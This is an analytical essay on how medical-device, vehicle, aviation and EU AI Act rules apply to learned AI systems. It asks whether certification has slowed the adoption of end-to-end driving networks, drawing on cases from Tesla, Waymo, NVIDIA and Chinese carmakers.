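The Chamber also finds the line between non-directive and action-directing functions unclear and asks for worked examples, though it agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. It would like reviewers to count the harm of sending healthy people to hospital as well as the harm of keeping sick people at home. It rejects "competency" as a measure and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising an urgent case. Those tests would be easier to specify, but a good score on each task would not show that the device handles a whole consultation well.

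Opinions on monitoring were already divided. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued in earlier comments reported by MedTech Dive that existing quality rules are robust and that prescriptive new duties could undermine safety and innovation. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but said that in her experience they don't always do so.

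Health care provider groups took a similar view in October, asking the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). That argument is strongest for a company that trains its own model. A company that uses another developer's model may know little more about its inner workings than the hospital does, and a voluntary master file would give the FDA information that the device maker might not see.

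## How can learned systems avoid certification?

A maker's duties depend on the legal class of its product, which usually depends on what the maker says the product is for and who is responsible for the result. Architecture seldom matters, so an opaque system can face a lighter test than a transparent one. For example, the FDA reviewed UpDoc's insulin calculator before it went on sale, although the calculator follows rules that a tester can work through by hand. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which discusses people's own medical records with them, in January 2026 without such a review.

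Some products avoid certification because lawmakers never meant the rules to cover them, and others because a company designed or described them to fit an exception. Both can be legal, and outsiders often struggle to tell which has happened.

### Cars: the driver stays responsible

In Europe, the maker of a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, has to satisfy Regulation 171. The new rules for automated cars will require makers to show that the system alone drives at least as well as a competent human, but makers of Level 2 systems don't have to show this. California requires a permit to test or deploy a car on public roads at Level 3 or above, but not at Level 2. Because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, federal scrutiny of these systems mostly starts after something has gone wrong.

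NHTSA has several investigations into Tesla's FSD. The most advanced one concerns crashes when glare or dust, for example, makes it hard to see. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which Newsday describes as a more serious level of scrutiny. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million cars.

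NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some cases it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, and its own analysis suggests the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Nine crashes are too few to give a reliable rate, and NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

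A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. It covered 2.88 million cars and started from 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In June 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving assistance system. His statement alone does not establish what caused the crash.

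That month the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. The letter also complained of dangerous gaps in the data NHTSA collects.

### How well can people supervise?

Drivers can only correct a mistake if they notice it in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The car needs

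30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 109 metres

to stop, so the driver must notice the danger at least 3.6 seconds before reaching the vehicle. An alert in the last second comes too late. An attentive driver may see the danger without an alert, but glare and dust impair human eyes too, and a driver might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the cameras can still see.

Better software can also make people worse supervisors. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver fails to catch one in 50. A mistake then gets past both of them every 50,000 miles. A later version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to its success and now misses one in ten. A mistake gets through every 100,000 miles, so software that is ten times better has made the car only twice as safe. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

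NHTSA's investigations can't provide the real figures, because they start from reported failures and leave out the mistakes that drivers caught. They do show that supervision sometimes fails when the car gives little or no warning. The record on Dutch roads since the approval is more encouraging, but it doesn't show how often drivers had to step in.

### Medicine: advice that a doctor can check

Under section 520(o) of the US device law, in force since 2016, software that helps health professionals make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions, and the examples in the table are based on that guidance.

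| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse a medical image, signal or pattern | Uses a radiologist's written report | Reads the scan itself |
| Works with medical information | Uses clinical guidelines and a lab result | Uses data that nobody can trace to an accepted source |
| Supports a professional's decision | Lists treatment options for a doctor | Tells a patient how much insulin to take |
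| Lets the professional review the basis for the advice | Shows which guideline each option comes from | Sounds an alarm for sepsis, leaving little time to check |

The conditions are the same whether engineers wrote the software's rules or trained them. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA separates how software generates an output from the role the output plays in a decision. A calculator that gives a diabetic patient a mealtime insulin dose is therefore a device, even if it only does arithmetic. A learned system that ranks cancer drugs for an oncologist may not be a device if the oncologist can see the studies behind the ranking.

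The fourth condition comes closest to requiring transparency. To meet it, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data it used and how well the software did in clinical studies. The software should also show what information it had about the patient and what was missing. One of the agency's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, developed on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the condition because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, which variables most influenced its advice, or whether the training and test data were independent.

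Doctors must be able to review the basis for the advice, but they don't have to understand the network's calculations. However, language models can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how they reached the answer. A doctor who checks the cited guideline can catch advice that contradicts it, but may not notice that the model didn't account for a relevant symptom.

### One recommendation or several?

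Under the FDA's 2022 interpretation, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list was a device. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) reports that developers deliberately avoided this classification by offering several choices even when only one was clinically appropriate. This made the products less useful without making them safer. The FDA relaxed its interpretation on 6 January 2026.

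If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA now uses "enforcement discretion", meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the third condition, so the FDA could later decide to enforce them. The policy can cover a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from information such as blood pressure and smoking, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger found no indication of where the limit lies between the two.

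They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a badly validated risk score can mislead a doctor. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. The guidance supports both readings, since the agency still regulates image analysis and urgent alarms but has stopped enforcing its rules for some products that give doctors a specific answer.

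The exclusion can favor modular products. Software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation can benefit from FDA enforcement discretion, but only if it doesn't also read the image. A company with separate programs for the two jobs could therefore sell the writing program without FDA review, while a company that uses a single network for both has no separate writing program to sell.

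### Wellness products and chatbots

Software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" also falls outside the definition of a device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also doesn't intend to examine whether low-risk general wellness products are devices. Whether this policy covers a product can depend on how its claims are worded. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) excludes a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder, but allows a claim that software tracks sleep, work and exercise, which as part of a healthy lifestyle "may help living well with anxiety".

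The January 2026 revision of this policy covers more products. The FDA had warned the wearables company WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was inherently a diagnostic function. Wearables may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin, if the output is solely for wellness. They may suggest seeing a professional but may not call a reading abnormal, and Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse consumers. The FDA cautions that coverage by the policy does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

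In 2024 the diabetes technology company Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personalised wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission.

ChatGPT Health can't use the decision support exclusion, which covers only software for professionals. OpenAI relies on a statement of purpose instead. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and says that over 230 million people already ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Anthropic's terms for its health features contain a similar disclaimer, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

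*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a Petrie-Flom Center article by two students, argues that the disclaimer shouldn't decide whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA can also consider how customers use a product and how its maker designed it, and the article treats the lack of safeguards against seeking a diagnosis as a design choice. The opposite view is that answering general health questions doesn't make a chatbot a device, any more than it does a medical encyclopaedia, although an encyclopaedia doesn't tailor its answers to a reader's own test results.

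In an early test of the risk, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, and compared its 960 answers with the urgency that three physicians had assigned, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that the chatbot missed about 52% of the emergencies, often advising the patient to stay at home. Written cases differ from real conversations, and OpenAI may have improved the model since. But judging urgency is a narrow function that a device maker would have to test before sale, and OpenAI didn't need the FDA to accept any such test.

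### TEMPO: patients first, authorisation later

The FDA also runs a pilot programme, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), that lets selected devices reach patients without prior authorisation. It is linked to a payment scheme in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The agency accepts that these products are devices but agrees not to enforce certain requirements while their makers collect data.

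The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* gives the conditions. The maker must be based in the US, the device must not have the potential for serious risk, and patients must use it alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The FDA plans to take up to about ten makers in each of four areas of care. They must monitor performance, and the FDA expects them to seek ordinary authorisation eventually. A maker can ask the agency to waive requirements for informed consent and ethical review as well as premarket authorisation.

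Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's digital device pilot in July 2026, and three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to patients with significant depression or anxiety. MedTech Dive counts the agent among the generative devices in the pilot. A generative device can therefore treat patients under the pilot even though the FDA has not authorised any such device.

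Limbic's inclusion tests the limit on serious risk, because some people with depression become suicidal. MedTech Dive notes that another participant, SonderMind, has an app for depression and anxiety that is unsuitable for suicidal patients. Somebody therefore has to identify those patients. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) acknowledges that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for the uses in the pilot. But TEMPO gives regulators far more control than the wellness policy does, because the FDA chooses the companies and receives their data.

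### Aviation: a narrower way out

Aviation has exceptions too, but they rarely let a learned system control an aircraft with paying passengers. One is for level E software, for which DO-178C sets no objectives. A program that recommends films to passengers could qualify if its maker first showed that a failure couldn't interfere with anything important on board.

Software on the ground is not part of the aircraft's approved design, so an airline can use a learned tool to predict when a pump will wear out, provided it keeps following its approved maintenance programme. However, developers must qualify a tool for developing flight software if they use its output to replace a required check without verifying that output.

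Companies can also test a learned autopilot on an aircraft with an experimental certificate. The FAA issues these certificates for purposes such as research, without requiring the design to meet the usual standards. The aircraft generally can't carry passengers or cargo for payment, and it needs permission to fly over densely populated areas. A company can therefore use experimental flights to gather evidence, but it still needs certification to use the autopilot on an airliner.

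This route is narrower in aviation because engineers grade aircraft software by the harm its failure could cause, regardless of how its maker labels it. Pilot supervision can lower the grade, as it did for MCAS when Boeing wrongly assumed how pilots would respond to a failure, but the software remains part of a design that the aviation authority must approve.

### Exceptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. It must also do one of four limited jobs:

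- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- prepare for an assessment

A program that sorts job applications by language could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores applicants on their personality could not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt and must document that decision before sale. As with the FDA's exclusion, a company has a better chance of exempting a separate sorting program than a single model that sorts, scores and ranks.

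The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers disagree about how far it protects pre-release tests of powerful models. Suppose a developer tests an agent in a simulated company network, and a configuration error lets the agent attack a real one. The developer can argue that this was still pre-release testing. A regulator can answer that the simulation had effectively ended, but the Act defines real-world testing as testing done to gather data on the system's intended purpose, and an accident fits that definition poorly.

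A 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Those product laws still apply until then. The delay affects transparent and opaque systems alike, but it favours companies that are ready to sell early. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline.

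### Light rules for light products?

The argument for these exceptions is that regulators should concentrate on dangerous products and leave people in charge of the rest. This is convincing for a sleep tracker, where a full review would cost a lot and prevent little harm. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who worry about the new guidance, think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. The argument is also convincing for software that gives a ranked list of drugs to an oncologist who has the training and time to compare the list with the studies behind it.

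The case for exempting a system because a person supervises it is much weaker when that person can't do the job. The FDA's exclusion from medical device regulation doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, because professionals don't have time to review the advice, and the agency warns that people over-rely on automated suggestions most in these situations. If road regulators applied the same test, a Level 2 system that drives through city traffic would struggle to qualify, because its driver may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake. A consumer chatbot may have no professional supervising it.

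The claim that these rules steer monolithic AI towards the weakest scrutiny is only partly right. Networks that read medical images are often undivided, and the FDA expressly keeps them under regulation. The FDA's decision support exclusion and Article 6(3) can both give companies a reason to split a product. The claim fits supervised cars better, since a company can sell an end-to-end system at Level 2 without the evidence it would need to remove the driver. It also fits chatbots, but more because they are broad than because they are monolithic. A company can plausibly deny that its chatbot is meant for diagnosis when it also plans meals and explains insurance.

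The strongest evidence of deliberate avoidance comes from decision support, where developers reportedly changed what doctors saw to stay unregulated. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". But many of these tools handle administrative work, and a company that builds a scheduling assistant because it is easier to sell isn't evading a rule meant for diagnosis. OpenAI's case is harder to classify, because its disclaimer may describe how the company wants the product used, while millions of people use it differently.

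Tesla's Level 2 classification is accurate as long as FSD needs a driver, so the classification alone doesn't show that Tesla is avoiding certification. The stronger complaint is about marketing. According to Newsday, regulators and car experts have called the original name, Full Self-Driving, misleading because drivers must always watch the road. A company that relies on its customers' attention to stay in a lighter legal class has a particular duty not to give them reasons to stop watching the road.

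## Have these regimes slowed the move to end-to-end systems?

Tesla's end-to-end driving system reached European customers about two years after American ones, and the wait for approval was a large part of the reason. But the modular system Tesla sold before it never reached Europe, so the delay seems to have more to do with what the car does than with how Tesla built its software.

Certification could hold back end-to-end systems by delaying finished products, discouraging research, or leading companies to surround a network with conventional software. If it does hold them back, companies would adopt end-to-end designs later where an authority has to approve a car before sale. Driverless cars would contain more conventional checks than cars with a supervising driver, because they need more safety evidence. Some companies would also keep modular designs even where an end-to-end one would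 drive better.

### Who switched, and when

| Maker | Design and date | Level | Rule at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, US | End-to-end since 2024 | 2 | Self-certification |
| Tesla, Netherlands | End-to-end since April 2026 | 2 | Type approval, with exemptions |
| XPeng, Li Auto and Huawei, China | Versions they call end-to-end since 2024 | 2 | No mandatory standard specific to Level 2 |
| Waymo, US | Modules trained together, described in December 2025 | 4 | Self-certification, plus state permits in California |
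| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | End-to-end network beside a classical system, presented in January 2026 | 2 | Self-certification in the US, type approval in Europe |
| Wayve | End-to-end since 2017; deal with Stellantis in May 2026 | 2 | Depends on where the cars go on sale |
| Mobileye | Several learned and conventional components | 2 to 4 | Both kinds |
| Airliner makers | No known learned planner in a certified airliner | – | Approval before service |

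Tesla offers the best comparison because it sells similar cars under two sets of rules. In 2024, FSD version 12 replaced about 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network, according to vionwinnie's *Survey*, a review of the field on a personal website. No American authority had to approve the change, but the Dutch authority tested the system for more than 18 months before approving it.

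The older version of FSD, which had a hand-written planner, provides a rough control. Tesla opened it to every North American buyer of FSD in November 2022. If European rules worked mainly against end-to-end networks, this version should have been easier to bring to Europe, yet Tesla never got it onto city streets there. The comparison is imperfect because Regulation 171 dates only from 2024 and the older version faced stricter steering rules. Still, both versions did things that European rules restricted, such as turning at junctions without the driver's input.

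Wayve, a British company, has trained a single network for the whole driving task since 2017. It plans to supply carmakers, including Nissan and Stellantis, and its agreement with Stellantis covers hands-free driving under supervision. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to many carmakers, chose to combine several specialised components instead. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argued in 2024 that such a system would become reliable enough sooner than one large network. This is an engineering argument that Mobileye would have reason to make under any approval regime.

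Aviation is weaker evidence that certification has slowed the move to end-to-end systems than it first appears. EASA accepts no learned software at the two strictest levels, and a planner that controlled an airliner would almost certainly belong there. But aircraft makers also have less to gain from learned planners than carmakers do. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s without learned software, because an aircraft follows a planned route and controllers keep other traffic away from it. A car has to deal with cyclists, delivery vans and children, and hand-written rules for all of these are much harder to get right. It would therefore be unsurprising if airliners lacked learned planners even under lenient rules.

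### China wrote its rules after the switch

The Chinese companies XPeng, Li Auto and Huawei introduced end-to-end driver assistance in 2024, before China had a mandatory standard for it. The term "end-to-end" was used loosely, however, and XPeng's first version consisted of three linked networks. By mid-2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had some form of combined driver assistance. More than 30% had navigation-assisted driving, in which the car follows a route under the driver's supervision, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

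China's industry ministry published a draft standard in September 2025. Ge (2025), in *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, described growing public concern at the time. The final version, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sun (2026), in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布*, writes that the standard was introduced because product quality was uneven, the limits of what the systems can do were unclear, and driver misuse was causing frequent accidents. None of these reasons relates to the structure of the software.

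The standard sets separate requirements for systems that keep to a single lane, systems that handle several lanes, and navigation-assisted driving. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), it allows different technical approaches, and authorities will judge a system by track tests, road trials and document reviews. Nearly 40 carmakers and technology companies helped draft it. Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026) calls it the first mandatory rule specifically for Level 2 products and reports that it is part of vehicle type approval. The standard also covers marketing claims, which have caused trouble for Tesla in other places.

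China has also published its first mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to TechNode. It covers driving, safety assurance and remote assistance, among other things.

The Chinese dates are consistent with the claim that companies move faster where they don't need a specific approval, but also with a simpler explanation, equally well supported by the dates, that Chinese carmakers were competing hard with one another and copied a design that seemed to be working for Tesla. The new standard can't have delayed the switch, which came first, but it could still change what the companies build next.

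### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a more elaborate design to address the problem of evidence. Its driving software, NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, runs two complete programs, or stacks, at the same time. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the two stacks interact (transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*).

One stack is Alpamayo, a network trained end to end from camera images to steering, braking and acceleration. The other is a classical stack, which NVIDIA spent six or seven years building so that engineers could trace how it works. Both follow the same traffic. A third component, the policy and safety evaluator, assesses whether Alpamayo can handle the situation safely. Alpamayo drives if the evaluator's confidence is high; otherwise, the classical stack takes over.

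Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, described the classical stack a little differently in an interview with Davies (2026) for *Level 4 self-driving cars may come to Europe next year*. He called it a guard that keeps the car from making mistakes, and said the company does not depend on the AI model alone. A guard that blocks bad paths has to detect danger, but it doesn't have to be able to drive across town, as a stack that takes over the driving would. NVIDIA may well use its classical stack for both jobs, but the public accounts don't make clear how the work is divided.

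The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture in aviation, where a monitor switches control to a simpler program. The drone's monitor in the earlier example triggered the switch by comparing a distance with a limit, a check that engineers can verify completely. NVIDIA's evaluator instead has to estimate whether a network has interpreted a street correctly, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong interpretation.

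Invented figures show what depends on the evaluator. Suppose Alpamayo alone would make ten dangerous errors in 100,000 hours. The evaluator catches nine of them in time, and the classical stack deals with all nine. The evaluator also hands over once an hour when there was no need, and the classical stack makes a dangerous error in one of every 50,000 of these handovers. In 100,000 hours the car then makes

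1 missed error + 100,000 / 50,000 = 3 dangerous errors

instead of ten. Two of the three come from the classical stack. A more cautious evaluator might catch the last of Alpamayo's errors, but if it had to hand over five times an hour to do so, the classical stack would make ten errors of its own.

### What has NVIDIA verified?

NVIDIA describes the two-stack design as predictable and verifiable, and it lists several outside assessments.

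| Assessment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conformity with ISO 26262 at ASIL D | The operating system, DriveOS 6.0 |
| Certification by TÜV SÜD | The company's cybersecurity process |
| Assessment by TÜV Rheinland | DRIVE AV, against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems |
| Five stars from Euro NCAP | The whole car, including crash protection and features such as emergency braking |

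None of these gives the rate at which Alpamayo chooses a dangerous path. Huang said that every line of code in the car was safety certified, but a network's decisions are determined by its weights, and the ASIL D result applies to the operating system underneath. He was more careful about the network itself, saying that nobody could know it was perfectly safe without driving it forever, and he gave this as the reason for the second stack.

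The version of Alpamayo in the car is probably also smaller than the 10-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA's engineers tested with degraded images, so those test results may not apply to it. When NVIDIA announced the larger model, it said developers could adapt it into smaller models for use in vehicles.

NVIDIA and Mercedes still sell the system at Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it. Quartz quotes Kani as saying that the car is telling its driver "you cannot trust me". He thinks Level 4 would need more computing power and redundant sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with lasers. No Level 2 rule required a second driving stack, and Tesla got its Dutch approval without announcing one. The CLA therefore doesn't fit the prediction that conventional checks appear mainly in driverless cars.

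The prediction could still hold if NVIDIA designed for evidence it expects to need later. In announcing a new Mercedes S-Class, NVIDIA calls the same combination of end-to-end AI and classical stacks "L4-ready". This explanation is plausible, but a company that distrusted its own network would make the same choice.

### Is this modular planning or only a checker?

In Huang's account, modular planning survives as a backup. The classical stack can produce its own path, and an engineer can trace how it did so. But when traffic is ordinary and the evaluator's checks pass, the path comes from the network, and nobody has inspected an explicit plan of the kind the classical stack produces. NVIDIA has not published the share of driving time that the classical stack handles, so it is unclear how much of the planning is still modular.

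The classical stack also makes it easier to adapt a system to local traffic law, which has little to do with certification. Davies reports that NVIDIA uses the same end-to-end model in every country and adapts only the rule-based safety stack to local driving requirements. Changing a written rule about turning right at a red light is quicker than retraining a network and checking what else changed. A supplier with customers on three continents therefore has a reason to keep such a layer even where nobody certifies software.

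### How Waymo's cars plan

Waymo's design has moved far from the textbook modular system. In July 2025, Li's article for the Edge AI and Vision Alliance still described both Waymo and its Chinese counterpart Apollo Go as running separate modules with hard-coded rules. Five months later, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described a single foundation model with three large parts that the company trains together.

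A fast sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may detect only free space, while the language model can suggest turning around. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path.

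The three parts of Waymo's model exchange learned numerical codes, which carry more information than a box and a label. They also produce structured data that engineers can read, such as objects and road layouts. During training, an error in the final path leads to corrections in all three parts. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" is a way of training, which developers can apply to a system with modules. Guan and colleagues also define the term by how a system is trained, so Waymo's model counts as end-to-end under their definition.

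A separate validation layer outside the model checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable for expanding safely at Level 4. Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving because of the risk of failures that nobody can explain, but it is just as critical of the old approach of using many small modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti".

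The validation layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so an assessor who wanted to verify it would run into some of the same problems as with the planner. Waymo calls the layer independent, but this is hard to judge from outside. In the company's 2025 description, the decoder produces both the paths and signals for validating them. If the layer relied on those signals to locate cyclists, it could miss one that the decoder had missed.

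Waymo's cars support the prediction about higher levels of automation, because they have both readable intermediate data and a separate check. Tesla is a partial counterexample. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 using a version of its end-to-end system, with an employee in the passenger seat, when Texas required no permit. Wayve's design may be less purely end-to-end than the company advertises. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in one of Wayve's diagrams, but no details of how it works.

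### Evidence from crashes

Waymo's crash record shows that a company can demonstrate good safety results without first making its software fully inspectable, because studies of that record need only crash counts, miles driven and a fair comparison with human drivers.

Most of the early evidence came from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons with human crash rates that Kusano and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025. An insurance study counted liability claims instead of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports its results, including a comparison with the newest human-driven cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, released an independent study in July 2026 and summarised it in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than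 people* (2026).

| Study | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes; 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims; 90% fewer than for the newest cars |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes; 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
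| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections; 92% fewer that injured pedestrians |

In the insurance study, Waymo's reduction in injury claims was only two percentage points smaller when its cars were compared with the newest models, so the result doesn't depend much on including older cars without automatic braking.

IIHS had to clean the crash data before comparing driverless cars with human drivers, because companies had to report even trivial contacts from 2021 to 2024, the period it studied, while human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736. Of those kept, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. These cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San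 Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Other researchers might have classified the borderline crashes differently, but the overall reduction is too large for that to explain it.

Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026, enough to draw some conclusions about severe crashes. They imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, so chance matters, but even the upper end of a 95% range, about nine crashes, would be a reduction of roughly 85%. Waymo has done least well at avoiding rear-end crashes. It had 88 of these with injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up about half of its injury crashes.

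None of these studies examined the software, so researchers could use the same methods to study an undivided network. But the results don't show that such a network would do as well. Waymo's cars have a validation layer and several kinds of sensor. Waymo also replaced many small modules with a few large ones while the cars were accumulating these miles, and nobody has published separate crash rates for the old and new designs.

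The method also depends on Waymo's cooperation. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because the other companies don't disclose their mileage. A regulator that wanted to rely on outcomes instead of inspecting designs would first have to require companies to report mileage.

### Other reasons to keep modules or drop them

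Companies have several reasons of their own to choose one design over another, and most of them would apply without any approval rules.

Performance has mostly pushed companies towards learned planning. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company gave up its modular code because it was hard to write human values into it. A programmer would have to decide, for instance, how long to wait behind a delivery van before crossing the centre line. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that perception has a similar problem, because nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. Hardly any public evidence supports the third prediction, that companies keep a modular design even though an end-to-end one drives better. Showing this would require testing both designs in the same car, and no company has released such a test. The closest evidence is EASA's remark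 about applicants turning to rule-based AI.

Limits on computing power and speed explain part of Waymo's structure. In 2024 the company published EMMA, a research model that went from camera images to a path in one network. It needed too much computing power and was poor at locating objects. Waymo also finds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so its cars also have a fast encoder. But Li notes that several modules, each with its own encoder, can need more computing power than one shared network.

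The classic argument for modules is that they make debugging easier, and Elluswamy confirmed that Tesla once used them for that reason. Tesla then dropped them without any change in American rules. Waymo had the same reason to keep its modules but found that a large number of small ones became impossible to maintain. Easier debugging was not enough to keep either company on the old design, whatever it contributed in the early years.

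Supply chains also affect how quickly carmakers adopt end-to-end systems. Carmakers have traditionally bought their parts from many suppliers, which is easier when each part has a fixed interface. Tesla and Waymo write their own driving software and could redesign all of it at once. Established carmakers in Europe would therefore adopt end-to-end systems later, which is also what would happen if regulation were slowing adoption.

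Liability is the hardest factor to separate from regulation. A company without a driver to blame has to answer for crashes itself, and a validation layer helps it persuade a court, an insurer and its own board that it took care. A failure can do a company serious harm even without a lawsuit. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo might therefore have built its checks even if it had never needed a permit.

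Factors other than approval also appear to hold products back sometimes. In January 2026 Davies relayed a German press report that Mercedes was pausing Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system already approved in Europe and the US.

### Release, research and the shape of the product

There is fairly strong evidence that approval rules have delayed releases. It includes Tesla's wait and Kani's statement to Davies that NVIDIA has to go "as fast as regulation allows". Huang had just announced that the CLA's system would reach the US in the first quarter of 2026 and Europe in the second, but Kani guessed that supervised driving of this kind would arrive in Europe at the end of the year.

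Research on end-to-end driving seems to have continued despite these regimes. Wayve raised a billion dollars in 2024 for an end-to-end system, years before it had a mass-market product. Waymo published its work on EMMA, and NVIDIA released Alpamayo for other developers to use. A company can train a network, test it with a safety driver and publish the results long before it needs type approval. The effect on research could be larger in aviation, because a company that sees no way to certify a learned planner has less reason to fund its development.

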